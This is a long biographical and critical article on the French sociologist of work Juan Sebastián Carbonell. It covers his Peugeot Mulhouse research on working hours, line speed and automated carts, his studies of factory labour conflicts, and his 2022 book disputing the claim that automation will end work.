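# Juan Sebastián Carbonell: the career and published work of a French sociologist of work

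## Doctoral research at the Peugeot factory in Mulhouse, to 2018

Juan Sebastián Carbonell is a sociologist of work and industrial relations who earned his doctorate in France in 2018 with a study of workers at the Peugeot car factory in the eastern city of Mulhouse. In two later books for general readers, *Le futur du travail* (2022) and *Un taylorisme augmenté* (2025), he argues that automation and artificial intelligence degrade work more than they abolish it. He asks the same questions about AI that he first asked about an assembly line: who decides how people work, and who gains when that changes.

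Sociologists use the term "labour process" for the way managers and workers actually organise, carry out and control work. The best-known attempt to redesign it is Taylorism, which the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor developed around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to study and time each job, split it into small prescribed tasks and keep the planning for themselves.

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American coppersmith turned publisher, built a general theory around Taylorism, arguing that capitalist management tends to deskill work. In his account, managers first collect workers' know-how, then separate the planning of a job from its execution and use their control of that knowledge to dictate each step. Deskilling is the resulting loss of skill and autonomy, whether the know-how ends up in a planning office or in a machine. The employer can fill the simplified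 jobs with lower-paid workers and depends less on any one of them. Critics replied that Braverman had written a history of management's intentions and said little about how workers resist or bend the rules. Carbonell's Mulhouse research contributes a good deal on this point, although it deals mostly with control over time and only marginally with skill.

### The plant and the fieldwork

In March 2015, Carbonell was a doctoral student at the Centre Maurice Halbwachs, a social science laboratory in Paris, and spoke at its doctoral day (Centre Maurice Halbwachs, 2015). His talk described how a young worker at a car-parts supplier became a union activist during the economic crisis. He had already begun his fieldwork at Mulhouse, which ran from 2013 to 2017. French sociologists had written much about factory closures since the 2008 crisis, but Carbonell (2018) asked in *Dix minutes, c’est rien*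 what happened to the workers who kept their jobs.

Their numbers were shrinking at Mulhouse. The site belonged to PSA, the group that made Peugeot, Citroën and DS cars, and was its second largest in France. Carbonell (2020), in *L’éclatement du cadre temporel fordien dans l’industrie automobile*, gives a workforce of 7,800 at the start of 2013 and 6,100 permanent staff four years later. The workforce was also ageing, with the share of employees aged 55 and over rising from 16.4 per cent in 2010 to 19.9 per cent in 2016.

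Two union officials, one from each of the large national confederations CGT and CFDT, helped Carbonell gain access. He held long, often repeated interviews with workers in final assembly and in the body shop, where robots weld the car's frame. He reports about sixty interviews in the 2018 article but about fifty in later publications. Because his first contacts were activists, he gradually sought out workers further from the unions. He also read company staff reports, union leaflets and the minutes of the works council, where management announced each month's production and hours. He acknowledges that the minutes are an imperfect record, because breakdowns and missing parts kept disrupting the announced timetable, but they were regular enough for him to follow changes in hours from month to month.

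### What the unions gave and what they got

A competitiveness agreement (*accord de compétitivité*) is a company-level deal in which unions accept more flexible hours or lower labour costs in return for promises about jobs or production. A national accord between employers and unions encouraged such deals from January 2013. Carbonell points out in *The industrial time crisis* that the terms of these agreements can be worse for the employee than those of the individual employment contract, although legal minimums such as the minimum wage still apply.

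In July 2012, PSA announced that it would close its plant at Aulnay-sous-Bois, near Paris, and cut thousands of jobs elsewhere. *Négocier et contester la nouvelle organisation du temps de travail* (Carbonell, 2019) follows the bargaining that came next. In September 2013, management proposed to cut or abolish several bonuses, halve the premium for Saturday work and make hours more flexible. On 11 September, about 900 of the 7,400 employees at Mulhouse walked out, the largest strike there since 1989. Management then left the night and end-of-summer bonuses unchanged and softened some of the other cuts, but kept the measures on working time.

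In return, PSA promised to build a million vehicles a year in France, close no plant before 2016, launch a new model in each of its assembly plants and invest 1.5 billion euros over three years. Four unions signed this "New Social Contract" on 24 October 2013. The CGT and the CFDT refused, saying the company was offering nothing real in exchange. Later job losses give their objection some support, as the Mulhouse site lost 1,300 employees between June 2013 and June 2016. PSA could cut that many jobs without breaking its word because its promises covered plants and production, but not the size of the Mulhouse workforce.

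When negotiators met again in 2016, PSA was profitable and Mulhouse had more orders for the Peugeot 2008 than it could comfortably fill. The CFDT used this to ask for money, and signed the second agreement, the "New Momentum for Growth", in July. It did not ask for the old rules back, and its secretary at the plant told Carbonell that doing so would have been asking for a dream.

### Saturdays and the hours account

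The 1999 agreement that brought in the 35-hour week at PSA had already allowed six-day weeks, and a local amendment of 2002 allowed work every other Saturday. These Saturdays had carried a premium of 50 per cent. The 2013 agreement removed the premium, made the morning shift's Saturdays part of the normal timetable and entered the hours in an individual account.

The account kept a balance of days for each worker. The balance fell when management cancelled a shift for lack of orders and rose when the worker did an extra Saturday. Between minus five and plus five days, the extra Saturday brought no extra pay. Above plus five, the worker could claim either overtime pay, at 125 per cent of the normal rate, or time off. Below minus five, idle days counted as short-time work, at reduced pay.

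The 2016 agreement widened the band to between minus twelve and plus eight days. Carbonell grants that this gave workers real protection when sales fell, since their first twelve idle days no longer cost them wages. But they owed those days, so someone at the bottom of the band had to work twelve extra days to get back to zero and eight more before the overtime rate applied. The CFDT won a premium of 25 per cent on one worked Saturday in three. The CGT spoke of "free Saturdays", and the phrase caught on.

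Another effect was that people in the same factory no longer worked the same calendar. After one breakdown, the body shop had worked one more Saturday than final assembly, so on a later Saturday its workers earned the premium and their colleagues on the assembly line did not. Union representatives asked management to realign the shifts, partly because of pay and partly so that the same people would not bear all the fatigue. Carbonell, drawing on the sociologist Paul Bouffartigue, notes the irony that unions were now defending the fixed collective hours that employers had once fought to impose on workers.

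### Ten minutes on the line

The smallest measure came up most often in the interviews. PSA called it the "daily production guarantee", but everyone in the plant used the English word *overtime*. If a team leader thought the day's production target was in danger, he could lengthen the shift by ten minutes, or by twenty at night. PSA began to apply the measure in early 2014. Toyota had used a similar scheme in northern France since 2001.

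Carbonell describes what this meant for each shift. The morning team worked from 5.20 to 13.06, with two ten-minute breaks and a 31-minute meal break at 11.00. Team leaders had until 10.30 to announce overtime, which cut the meal break to 21 minutes. They had until 18.00 to announce it to the afternoon team, whose shift then ended at 20.42 instead of 20.32. The line produced roughly one car a minute, so the extra ten minutes gave the company about ten more cars and each worker about two euros.

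The ten minutes added 2.4 per cent to the 415 minutes that the morning team normally worked between breaks, but took away almost a third of the meal break. Henri, a 54-year-old assembly worker, had worked out with his colleagues that going to the toilet and washing their hands left 17 minutes of the shortened break, after taking four, and that heating a meal in the microwave took two or three more. With the full break, he had about twenty minutes to eat in peace. Another worker, Mohamed, described a table where people ate without talking, while the smokers went outside to save time.

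*Overtime* made it harder for workers on the afternoon shift to get home. The factory stands in a forest six kilometres from Mulhouse, and many workers relied on company buses. Even when *overtime* applied to only one section of the plant, it delayed the buses for everybody. One CFDT delegate estimated that the number of afternoon-shift workers taking the buses had halved.

In Carbonell's interpretation, workers were angriest that the extra time was compulsory and unpredictable. Nicole, a 55-year-old who supplied parts to the line, planned to go home until a CGT delegate warned her that management could discipline her for leaving her post.

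On 23 November 2016 angry workers held short strikes. Management announced *overtime* to the morning shift at 10.38, eight minutes late, and several assembly workers refused to do it. Henri, who organised one stoppage, recalled that three people walked out, a fourth followed, and the line stopped. That afternoon Nicole's team came back from its break at 18.31 instead of 18.21, withholding the ten minutes that management wanted to add. Her supervisor then told the strikers that a breakdown elsewhere had made the extra time unnecessary. Management made up the lost cars with more *overtime* on the night shift.

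The strikers objected that management used the scheme too often and broke its own deadline, but they did not demand that it be abolished, and Carbonell does not present these walkouts as a revolt. He borrows a distinction from the historian E. P. Thompson, who wrote that workers in early industry first fought against the new clock time and later fought about it. At Mulhouse, an announcement that came a few minutes late had become grounds for a strike, which suggests that the strikers had already half accepted the rule.

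### Catching up, or producing more

Management justified the extra time as a way to recover lost production. Carbonell checked this against the works council minutes and found that both production lines beat their targets every month from October 2013 to June 2014. In June 2014 the Peugeot line lost production of 85 cars and still finished 247 above its target.

His figures undermine the claim that extra time only filled gaps, but they do not show how much of the surplus came from extra time. He also cites January 2013, when the Citroën line lost 374 cars to computer failures and other stoppages but ended with a surplus of 692. That was a year before *overtime* began, so the scheme cannot explain it. Planners also built an allowance for stoppages into the targets, so every breakdown avoided produced a surplus without anyone working longer.

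Management could also speed up the line. In what the plant called *runs*, supervisors did this for a short period, usually at the start of the day and often without telling anyone, cutting the time for each car from 70 seconds to 64. Christian, a CGT activist in assembly, described a morning when he and his colleagues thought they were simply tired, until they timed the line and found that it had sped up. After a new assembly shop opened in 2017, the normal pace settled at 57 seconds per car, or about 63 cars an hour, up from 51. This is intensification in the strict sense, meaning more work in the same working time and at the same level of skill.

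### Who could adapt, and who wore out

Carbonell shows how much workers' ways of coping with the new hours depended on their age, contract and union ties. Mohamed worked extra Saturdays and public holidays to build up credit for days off during Ramadan. Christian refused to work Saturdays on principle and knew how to request leave of absence. Craig, a young agency worker, felt that he could not refuse anything because his contract was always up for renewal. On mornings with *overtime*, he got away a few minutes before the break by telling his team's monitor that he badly needed the toilet.

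The contrast was sharpest in the body shop, where Mathieu, aged 25, loaded parts onto a robot. By working ahead of its cycle, he could build up a stock and take a longer break. Jean-Pierre, who was in his fifties and had medical restrictions, worked in the same section but could no longer get ahead. For him, the ten minutes cut into the time his body needed to recover.

Carbonell's chapter on health is mostly about fatigue. He uses the sociologist Marc Loriol's term "bad fatigue" for tiredness that people have not chosen and that normal rest does not remove. Mohamed said that after a six-day week his colleagues barely spoke or smiled the following Monday and Tuesday. His children complained that the family never did anything because he was tired. Marco, a 50-year-old assembly worker with serious health problems, said, "There are those who can hold on and those who can't." Jean-Pierre, who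 had spent seven months on sick leave, was too worn out for the job but had not reached 57, the age from which the company offered early retirement.

These accounts describe how people felt, and Carbonell had no medical data to compare them with. The closest measure is absenteeism among manual workers, which rose from 10.8 per cent in 2013 to 16.7 per cent in 2016. He interprets the rise as withdrawal by people who had no collective way to refuse Saturday work. This is plausible and fits several interviews. But the figure covers all kinds of absence, and the workforce was ageing, so illness may account for much of the rise.

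A study of one plant can trace the effects of a clause in an agreement down to the queue for the microwave, but it cannot show how typical the plant is, and Carbonell's own comparisons suggest that Mulhouse may not be. Renault's 2017 agreement allowed extensions of a full hour, but only on the afternoon shift, with several days' notice and at most eight times a month. PSA's agreement set no such limit. Even within PSA, managers at Saint-Ouen, a site due to close, almost never used *overtime*, while the Mulhouse unions complained of abuse. The same agreement could therefore affect workers very differently depending on a plant's orders. Carbonell later widened his research to labour conflicts at three industrial sites (Carbonell 2021, in *Penser l’entreprise à travers la diversité des conflits du travail*).

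Carbonell hardly discusses automation in his articles on working time, but he had already written about it in late 2018. In *La sociologie implicite du Comité invisible* (Carbonell, 2018), he used the Mulhouse material to discuss the Comité invisible, a widely read, anonymous group of French radical writers, and the claim that automation has made living labour unnecessary. Mulhouse was an awkward case for that claim because managers kept asking the remaining workers for more of their time, even as the factory employed fewer people every year.

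## Academic posts and research on car factories after the doctorate

After his doctorate, Carbonell worked at research centres in the Paris region and later at the University of Liège in Belgium. The car industry remained his main subject. At the end of 2018, his article on the Comité invisible listed two affiliations, the Centre Maurice Halbwachs and the Institut des sciences sociales du travail, a labour studies institute at Université Paris 1. By November 2020 he belonged to IDHES, a social science laboratory at the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay, and to GERPISA, an international research network on the car industry. He listed both again in 2021. These bylines don't include his job titles.

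More is known about the Liège post, but its dates are also unclear. When CEDEM, a migration research centre at the university, announced his 2025 book, it said he was doing a postdoc at the Faculty of Social Sciences. He had probably arrived by 7 January 2025, when several of his older publications were added to the university's repository. The repository lists him in the social sciences department and in a research group called PragmApolis. It also lists Liège as his affiliation for *The Factory of the Future?* (Carbonell, 2020), although the article itself lists Paris-Saclay.

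### Automated carts at Mulhouse

That article, published in the Italian journal *Sociologia del lavoro*, returns to the Peugeot plant. Between 2015 and 2017 PSA reorganised final assembly there, closing one of the two lines and re-equipping the other. Management called the result the "Factory of the Future", promised better working conditions and borrowed the language of digital manufacturing, or Industry 4.0, which means the use of connected sensors, robots and software in factories. The German and then the French government promoted this as a new industrial revolution. PSA also wanted to save money, since an audit for the industry ministry had judged its plants oversized and a single line was cheaper to run. In *The Factory of the Future?*, Carbonell compares management's promise with his Mulhouse interviews, nearly all of them with manual workers, and with the minutes of the assembly shop's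 health and safety committee.

On the old line, forklift drivers brought parts to racks beside the track, and fitters walked over, picked the right part for the next car and walked back. Under the new system, called full kitting, automated carts bring each car's parts to the workstation in a rack prepared for that car, which stays with the fitter throughout the operation. The carts run along magnetic strips on the floor, receive instructions over Wi-Fi and stop if somebody crosses their path. At the end of the line, they carry the empty racks back.

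The carts hurt the forklift drivers most directly. In *Le futur du travail*, Carbonell (2022) presents the carts as a case of substitution that helped to eliminate the drivers' posts. In 2018 he had written more cautiously that the carts replaced part of the work of the drivers, the staff who prepared parts and the fitters. He does not count the posts that were cut, and the fall in the plant's workforce cannot be used to measure the carts' effect, because PSA was closing a whole assembly line in the same period.

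One new job was the "kitter", who fills the racks. When a light flashes on a box, the kitter takes the parts, presses a button and moves to the next light. Warehouses use the same method. The kitter has to finish before the cart leaves, but some carts left without their kits. Kitters kicked the carts to make them stop, or ran after them. Alberto, a CFDT member, measured the carts' speed with tape and a timer and found that they sped up on certain stretches. Workers' representatives asked for a stop control like the cord that fitters can pull to halt the line, but did not get it.

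The fitters benefited. Craig, the young agency worker, used to run for missing parts and sometimes fitted a black hubcap instead of a chrome one, so he had set himself a daily target of zero wrong hubcaps. Now the right hubcap usually came in the kit. If it didn't, the mistake was the kitter's, and a fitter could stop the line without fearing a sanction.

The time operators saved on walking went into fitting parts. A logistics technician explained that operators used to walk long distances around their workstations and that the aim now was to keep everything within three metres of them. Together with a faster line, this intensified the work. Christian, the CGT activist, said the racks hemmed him in and he felt as if he were in prison. Alberto said that fitters used to judge from their own movement around the workstation whether they were early or late, and that without it they no longer knew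 where their stretch of the line began or ended.

Management tightened discipline at the same time. It banned coffee and biscuits at the workstation, which supervisors had long tolerated, and tried to negotiate an end to union T-shirts, arguing that the only colours in a premium factory should be those of the cars. The unions refused. Christian bought a coffee machine at a flea market, and his team drank from mugs they kept out of sight.

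The technician said the reorganisation was meant to make operators replaceable by anyone, without trade skills or serious training: "The goal is that anyone can do anything." This is Carbonell's most striking evidence of deskilling, but it is one technician's statement of an aim. PSA already used largely unskilled labour in assembly, and the fitters lost knowledge of the parts and some control over their own movements. The evidence for intensification is stronger because it includes the pace of the line as well as what workers said. However, most of the interviewees had union ties, and Craig, who took little interest in unions, spoke mainly of relief.

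Committee members, mostly from the CGT, filed a series of formal warnings of "serious and imminent danger" in the new shop, but few people opposed the reorganisation itself. Some delegates took the investment as a guarantee of jobs for the next few years, and even the more critical ones found it hard to make demands against the new system as a whole. They argued about safety and the pace of work and largely left skills aside.

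### Three kinds of conflict

In 2019 and 2020 Carbonell studied three other factories to see how the level at which a company bargains affects the way its workers protest. The work followed up the 2017 edition of REPONSE, a national survey of workplace relations in France. Researchers at the Centre Maurice Halbwachs had used the survey data to sort companies into those that did not bargain and those that bargained at the site, at a higher level or at both. Carbonell chose one factory from each of the three groups that bargained and gave the factories invented names. He studied one of them, a truck plant, alone and the other two with the sociologist Claude Didry. The research relied on union representatives and the texts of agreements, so management's side is largely missing.

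| Factory | Employees | Where it bargains | Type of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camion Production (trucks) | 730 | At the site | Rupture |
| Alliage Index (special steels) | 750 | At the site and in the parent group | Ritual |
| Cube Moteurs (engines) | 4,100 | Almost entirely in the parent group | Impeded |

A conflict of rupture breaks with a factory's habits, as at Camion Production, where the moderate CFDT was dominant and there had been no major dispute since the 1990s. In 2019 the workforce worked exhausting hours and the plant had an excellent year, but management warned that 2020 would be difficult and held wages down. In October, three unions that were more combative won the majority in the works council elections. When management rejected their wage demands in December, they called a strike that drew wide support. Its scale surprised the remaining unions, and one CFDT official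 said that they had opened a Pandora's box. These unions backed a new agreement that management proposed.

Work stoppages at Alliage Index recur with the annual wage talks, so Carbonell calls them ritual. Workers walk out for a few hours, or the unions threaten a walkout. Delegates at different sites text each other during the talks and use the largest rise won anywhere in the group as their benchmark. Management similarly compares productivity across the sites.

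An impeded conflict is one in which discontent has little outlet. Until 2013, Cube Moteurs, which belongs to a French car manufacturer, bargained on most subjects at the plant. Then the group signed a competitiveness agreement covering all its sites, and one local delegate said he had negotiated practically nothing in the five years since. In 2018, the CGT surveyed workers at the workshop gates. Of the 1,570 who answered, 80 per cent were unhappy with the outcome of the wage talks, but only about 150 people joined the union's walkout.

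Workers at the same factory had protested in 2013, when the agreement took 21 days of leave a year from shift workers and 17 from night workers. The CGT blocked the site six or seven times, and up to 1,300 people went on strike on a single day. Eighty employees went to the labour court and won in 2018, but the company appealed, and the case seems to have ended in compensation, leaving the agreement in place. Carbonell therefore also calls this conflict "potential", and says that a second agreement in 2017 brought in many new recruits, which weakened the old culture of protest.

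The most useful result is that wage bargaining stayed on site at the two smaller factories because they are legally separate subsidiaries of multinational groups, and the unions made use of this. Researchers often blame such legal separation for dividing workers and putting decisions out of their reach. The finding is suggestive at best, because it rests on three cases. Cube Moteurs is more than five times the size of the others and faced an uncertain future as the industry turned away from diesel engines, which could also explain why few of its workers struck over pay.

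### The decline of the French car industry

Fear for the future of the plant recurs throughout this research and is the subject of *The permanent restructuring of the French automotive industry* (Carbonell, 2022), a paper for GERPISA's 2022 colloquium in Detroit. Carbonell uses "permanent restructuring" to mean a succession of job cuts, relocations and closures that has become routine and no longer needs a crisis to set it off. He argues that the resulting uncertainty discourages disputes and disciplines unions. Over the same period, PSA and Renault moved bargaining from the factories to head office and used it mainly to lower costs, a tendency that the Covid crisis reinforced.

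Carbonell wrote the chapter *Travailler dans l'industrie automobile aujourd'hui* (2023) for *Que sait-on du travail ?*, a volume on work edited by the political scientist Bruno Palier. According to his figures, France made 3.3 million vehicles in 2004, 1.7 million in 2009 and 1.9 million in 2019. Between 2004 and 2020 the sector lost about 130,000 jobs, or 40 per cent of its workforce, leaving around 175,000. Carbonell attributes the job losses mainly to the fall in production, since assembly needs a great deal of labour. This is consistent with his figures, because output and employment fell by roughly the same proportion. If robots had been the main cause, employment would probably have fallen faster than output. However, he describes the decline in production as constant, although in his figures all of it happened before 2010.

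French manufacturers moved production first to eastern Europe and Turkey and later to North Africa. They made small, high-volume models in these countries and kept the expensive ones in western Europe. Carbonell treats this as a choice. He points to Germany, where manufacturers concentrated on expensive cars that require more skilled labour and maintained their own employment levels, although their suppliers relocated. In France, manufacturers used the threat of relocation to worsen conditions in the plants that remained.

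Competitiveness agreements were the main instrument. In July 2012 Sevelnord, a joint venture of PSA and Fiat, obtained a partial wage freeze and 21 extra minutes per shift in return for keeping jobs in France. A year later Française de Mécanique, an engine maker owned by PSA and Renault, obtained a wage freeze and extensions of up to an hour. At first the law allowed such deals only for companies in economic difficulty and required them to specify what employees got in return. Successive reforms up to 2017 lifted these conditions.

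The other source of intensification is lean production, the method developed at Toyota of making only what customers order, with as little stock and as few staff as possible. Its advocates promised workers more autonomy and more interesting jobs. In Carbonell's account, a plant with no spare stock or staff can absorb shocks only through longer days and temporary staff. When Toyota was increasing production in northern France in 2004, one worker in four was on an agency or fixed-term contract. Workers also faced pressure from their teammates, since one person's defects could cost the whole team its bonus.

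He then places digital manufacturing in this history. In the 1980s several manufacturers tried to automate part of final assembly and get rid of the hardest and most dangerous jobs. They gave up because heavily automated plants broke down too often and produced too many faults, and because lean production offered cheaper flexibility. Connected tools, by contrast, extend lean production. His example is again kitting, which had by then spread to assembly plants generally. It ties the fitters' pace to the arrival of the carts.

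### Burawoy, Bourdieu and the Comité invisible

Carbonell also helped translate *Conversations avec Bourdieu* (2019) by Michael Burawoy, a sociologist known for his research on why factory workers cooperate with management. The book presents imaginary debates between the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and Marxist thinkers. Carbonell had already drawn on Bourdieu for part of the argument in his 2018 article on the Comité invisible, in particular the idea that intellectuals can pass off their spontaneous view of society as sociology.

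In Carbonell's reconstruction, the Comité argues that automation leaves a few highly paid people to design and coordinate production, a larger group of unskilled workers to do the work machines don't, and a growing mass of people who are superfluous. Its model is the oil refinery, where workers supposedly do little but keep watch. The Comité concludes that a general strike is pointless when hardly anyone produces anything, and recommends blocking roads, pipelines and networks instead. Since anyone can do that, it no longer considers the working class necessary as a political force.

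Carbonell starts with the refinery, using a study by the sociologists Gwenaële Rot and François Vatin. Operators in the control room adjust the process on screens, but they depend on colleagues who walk the site, smell for gas and touch or strike the pipes, because the automatic readings are not fully reliable. In the 1990s only 28 per cent of French manual workers said their job was mainly watching machines. The share working on assembly lines was 11 per cent in 2005, the same as in 1978. Even with its new carts, the Mulhouse factory still had 5,047 manual workers in 2016, including 1,090 in maintenance.

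He is equally sceptical of the claim that insecure employment has dissolved the working class. In the nineteenth century, the Grand Bazar department store in Lyon employed staff hired by the day alongside permanent employees, and ironworks took on peasants for the winter. Insecure contracts spread from the 1980s, but by 2000 they covered only 11.8 per cent of the active population, and for many young people they were a step towards a permanent job.

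Carbonell's political conclusion draws on Bourdieu's view that naming a group can help bring it into existence, but only if the name corresponds to real divisions in society. Carbonell argues that the Comité's anonymous rebel, who could be anybody, doesn't correspond to any such division. His defence of the strike is less secure. He cites a rise in the share of French companies reporting labour conflict, from 21 per cent in 1996–1998 to 30 per cent in 2002–2004, but those figures were already old when he used them, and in 2021 he wrote that collective conflicts had declined over the previous decade.

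## The 2022 book Le futur du travail and the entry into public debate

Carbonell wrote *Le futur du travail* because predictions of the end of work differed greatly from what he had seen in factories and what researchers and workers described. In the introduction, he says he kept noticing this gap during about ten years of studying technological change at work, mainly in the car industry. The book disputes the end-of-work thesis, the claim that technology will soon make most human labour unnecessary. Carbonell argues that work is changing, often for the worse, but that society still depends on it. He also thinks that talk of the end of work makes capitalism look like the only possible future, often deliberately.

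Carbonell begins with Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which engineers run fully automated factories and nearly everyone else lives on a basic income and does more or less pointless tasks. Vonnegut had worked in publicity at General Electric, which was introducing machine tools that cut metal according to a numerical code. Until then, skilled machinists, many of them union members, had set the pace of production. Drawing on the historian David Noble, Carbonell says that managers wanted to use the new machines to get rid of most of these workers and discipline the rest. His present-day example is Tesla's car factory in Fremont, California, often cited as a model of production without humans. In 2018 about 10,000 people worked there, not counting contractors, and Tesla's head, Elon Musk, admitted that the company had automated too much.

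### Four effects on work

The first of the book's five chapters is called "La fin du travail n'aura pas lieu" ("The end of work will not take place"). It starts with a famous 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that automation threatened about 47 per cent of US jobs. Carbonell objects that automation usually takes over some of the tasks in a job and leaves others. He adds that job losses from automation are hard to count. A machine may reduce a factory's staff if output stays the same, but the company may also sell more and hire people. Across a whole industry, relocation or foreign competition may explain the losses.

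He also considers the forecasts for the United States exaggerated. In 2014 the American car industry had 117 robots for every 1,000 workers, while other industries had barely one. This shows how slowly robots had spread, but it does not refute Frey and Osborne, whose figure measured how exposed jobs were to automation, not how many would disappear.

Carbonell prefers to ask what technology does to the work itself, and he identifies four effects: substitution, deskilling or reskilling, intensification and control. Substitution means that a machine or software takes over human tasks. In a car paint shop, for instance, a robot can record the position of a painter's tool every twenty milliseconds and then repeat the whole sequence, which eliminates the painter's job. In steelmaking, computers took over part of the work, and one rolling mill lost two thirds of its workforce in thirty years.

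Automation can deskill some workers while reskilling others. Carbonell cites a chemical plant that the sociologist Pierre Naville described in 1963. After automation, the number of production workers fell from 700 to 550, while maintenance workers rose from 300 to 450. Total employment stayed at 1,000, but the production workers had to learn a different job, and Carbonell notes that employers sometimes find it easier to dismiss people than to retrain them. In car factories, some operators moved up to run robotised lines, while skilled maintenance workers lost autonomy when managers assigned them to those lines under a foreman.

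Work often intensifies when a machine takes over simple tasks and managers fill the time saved with more productive ones. Carbonell acknowledges that this intensification is hard to measure and partly subjective. Control covers the power to dictate people's methods and pace of work, and to watch them. For example, the *Daily Telegraph* newspaper installed motion sensors in its offices without telling staff, to check how long they spent at their computers.

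These effects often come together, as they did with the automated carts at Mulhouse. Carbonell's other example comes from the sociologist David Gaborieau, who studied order pickers in supermarket warehouses. Pickers walk through the warehouse, stack boxes on a pallet and take it to a loading dock. They used to work from a paper list, but over about ten years many warehouses switched to a headset and microphone, with a computer voice telling the picker which boxes to take and how many. This frees the picker's hands and eyes, and average productivity rises by 10 to 15 per cent. Some of the gain presumably comes from not having to read a list, but pickers also have to lift more boxes.

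The job never required much formal skill, but pickers working from a list could prepare the order in their own way. They learned where products were and how much they weighed, and planned the whole pallet in their heads. Now that a voice gives them one instruction at a time, they can no longer plan the order this way. The warehouse is better evidence of deskilling than the carts are, because Gaborieau identified know-how that pickers had and could no longer use.

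### Checkouts and bank tellers

Self-service checkouts are Carbonell's main example of a failed forecast. When French supermarkets began installing them in the early 2000s, unions and consultants predicted the loss of tens or even hundreds of thousands of cashiers' jobs, and the CFDT campaigned against the machines. The machines were expensive, and retailers held back. About twenty years later, only 57 per cent of supermarkets larger than 2,000 square metres had them. Chains often added them when enlarging or opening a shop, and kept the staffed tills. Customers are also slower than cashiers, so replacing every till would have held up the queue.

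Carbonell concludes that self-service checkouts did not cause job losses, but he also says that supermarkets cut posts by taking advantage of the high turnover among cashiers. A chain could use the machines to avoid replacing cashiers who leave, and he gives no figures that would separate the effect of the machines from that of turnover.

His account of the work that remains is more convincing. In an interview with Aurélien Berthier (2024), *Les IA déplacent le travail mais ne remplacent pas des emplois*, he said that a cashier who watches several machines loses the short pauses between customers and much of the contact with them that gave the job some interest. Cashiers feel they have become security guards, and customers who don't notice the monitoring think the cashiers are idling.

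Carbonell's figures on bank tellers come from the economist James Bessen. Cash machines appeared in the 1970s and took over most of the tellers' tasks, but the number of tellers in the United States rose from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time advising customers. So machines can take over most of an occupation's tasks without reducing employment in it, if demand grows enough. The figures end in 2010, before many customers began to bank by phone.

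### Why companies automate slowly

Carbonell doubts that AI and digital manufacturing will end work, even if they differ from earlier technologies, because companies have little reason to spend heavily on new equipment. After decades of slowing growth, the expected gains in productivity are too small to justify the cost. He cites the American trade magazine *Assembly*, which called "lights-out" production, in factories without workers, a bad business model because people are more flexible than most machines and cost much less.

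He draws here on two books from 2020, by Aaron Benanav and Jason Smith, which he also reviewed with Solange Manche of the University of Cambridge. In *Repoliticising the future of work*, Manche and Carbonell (2022) praise Benanav and Smith for treating unemployment as a political question. They accuse automation theorists of blaming unemployment on technology and leaving the solutions to experts.

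If slow growth holds back investment, cheap devices should spread faster than expensive ones. Carbonell's examples fit this, since headsets became common in warehouses while robots remained rare in most American factories. But the cost of equipment is a poor reason to expect slow adoption of AI in offices, because a company can subscribe to a chatbot without rebuilding anything.

### Marx's machines and the unions' demands

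Carbonell thinks that the end-of-work thesis is useful to employers, so he asks why it is also popular on the left. He suggests that many people have misread the "fragment on machines", a passage in the *Grundrisse*, Karl Marx's notebooks of 1857–1858. Marx observes that a worker guides a tool, whereas a machine imposes its own pace and method on the worker. He then imagines that science and machinery will replace labour as the main source of wealth. After capitalism, people would measure wealth by their free time, and work would consist of supervising machines. The difference between work and leisure would gradually disappear.

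Carbonell objects that the fragment is an unfinished draft, full of digressions. The idea that labour stops being the source of wealth no longer appears in *Capital* (1867). Carbonell therefore considers the fragment a stage in Marx's thinking. This is a good reason not to cite Marx as an authority for the end of work, but it does not show whether the prediction is right.

Carbonell ends the chapter by asking what workers should do about automation. He rejects the idea that the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in 1811–1813, were blindly opposed to progress, and regards machine-breaking as one way to pressure employers. In 2017, workers at GM&S, a French car-parts supplier, rigged their factory with gas canisters and destroyed machines with a blowtorch. Actions like this helped draw media attention to disputes over job cuts when negotiations had stalled. But Carbonell warns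 that people who focus on the machines can lose sight of who owns them and why.

Carbonell proposes instead that unions demand automation on their own terms, through a large programme of public investment that would eliminate the hardest and most repetitive tasks and shorten working hours. Public money could also pay for machines that private companies do not find profitable enough. One obstacle, as he says himself, is that unions give little attention to how work is organised.

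### The other chapters and the reviews

The other four chapters deal with insecure employment, digital platforms, logistics and politics. In a review for the journal *Travail et Emploi*, the sociologist Laurent Willemez sets out Carbonell's objections to the "precariat", a supposed new class of insecure workers. Carbonell argues that the term divides the working class, helps spread neoliberal ideas and does not match the facts. He compares platform workers to the *tâcherons* of earlier times, who were paid by the task. In the chapter on logistics, he describes the warehouse and transport workers behind the apparently smooth flow of goods.

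In the last chapter, Carbonell says he wants people to spend less time working and to decide together what they produce and how. He rejects a universal basic income, proposals to "democratise" the company and the abolition of work.

Willemez praises the book as a wide-ranging synthesis that will introduce research on work to educated readers and activists. He adds that specialists will learn little new and that readers may notice gaps, though he does not consider this a fault in a book of this kind. He also contrasts it with Carbonell's closely documented articles on the car industry. In the first chapter, for example, only the carts come from Carbonell's own fieldwork, while the warehouse, checkout and teller cases come from other researchers. These cases broaden the argument, but Carbonell cannot examine them as closely as he examined Mulhouse.

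*La Nouvelle Revue du Travail* also published a review of the book in April 2023. Marion Beauvalet (2024), a management researcher at Université Paris Dauphine, reviewed it for *Réseaux*, a journal on communication and technology.

### Jacobin and Contretemps

The book also attracted attention outside universities. Soon after it came out, David Broder interviewed Carbonell for the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*. In *No, Automation Isn't Going to Make Work Disappear*, Broder introduces Carbonell as a critic of the idea that AI and automation are making most workers redundant, and stresses his view that the effects of new technology depend on workers' resistance as well as on management's plans.

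Carbonell's article *Pour redonner du sens au travail, il faut le libérer du capital*, written for the French left-wing review *Contretemps*, discusses a 2022 book on meaning at work by Thomas Coutrot and Coralie Perez. Coutrot and Perez used French labour ministry surveys from 2013 and 2016 to measure whether people felt that their work was useful, allowed them to act ethically and helped them develop. Employees with numerical targets found less meaning in their work, as did those who had been through more reorganisations. These are correlations, but they suggest that the tighter control Carbonell had described in factories and warehouses also matters in other workplaces.

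Carbonell disagrees with Coutrot and Perez about the remedy. They want employees, providers of capital and outside groups, such as customers and local residents, to run companies together. He asks who would provide the capital and how much power they would have. He also objects to the assumption that workers will put their jobs before the environment. The CGT at Renault had drawn up a plan to build a small, affordable electric car in France, and strikers at Total's Grandpuits refinery had proposed converting the site to other production.

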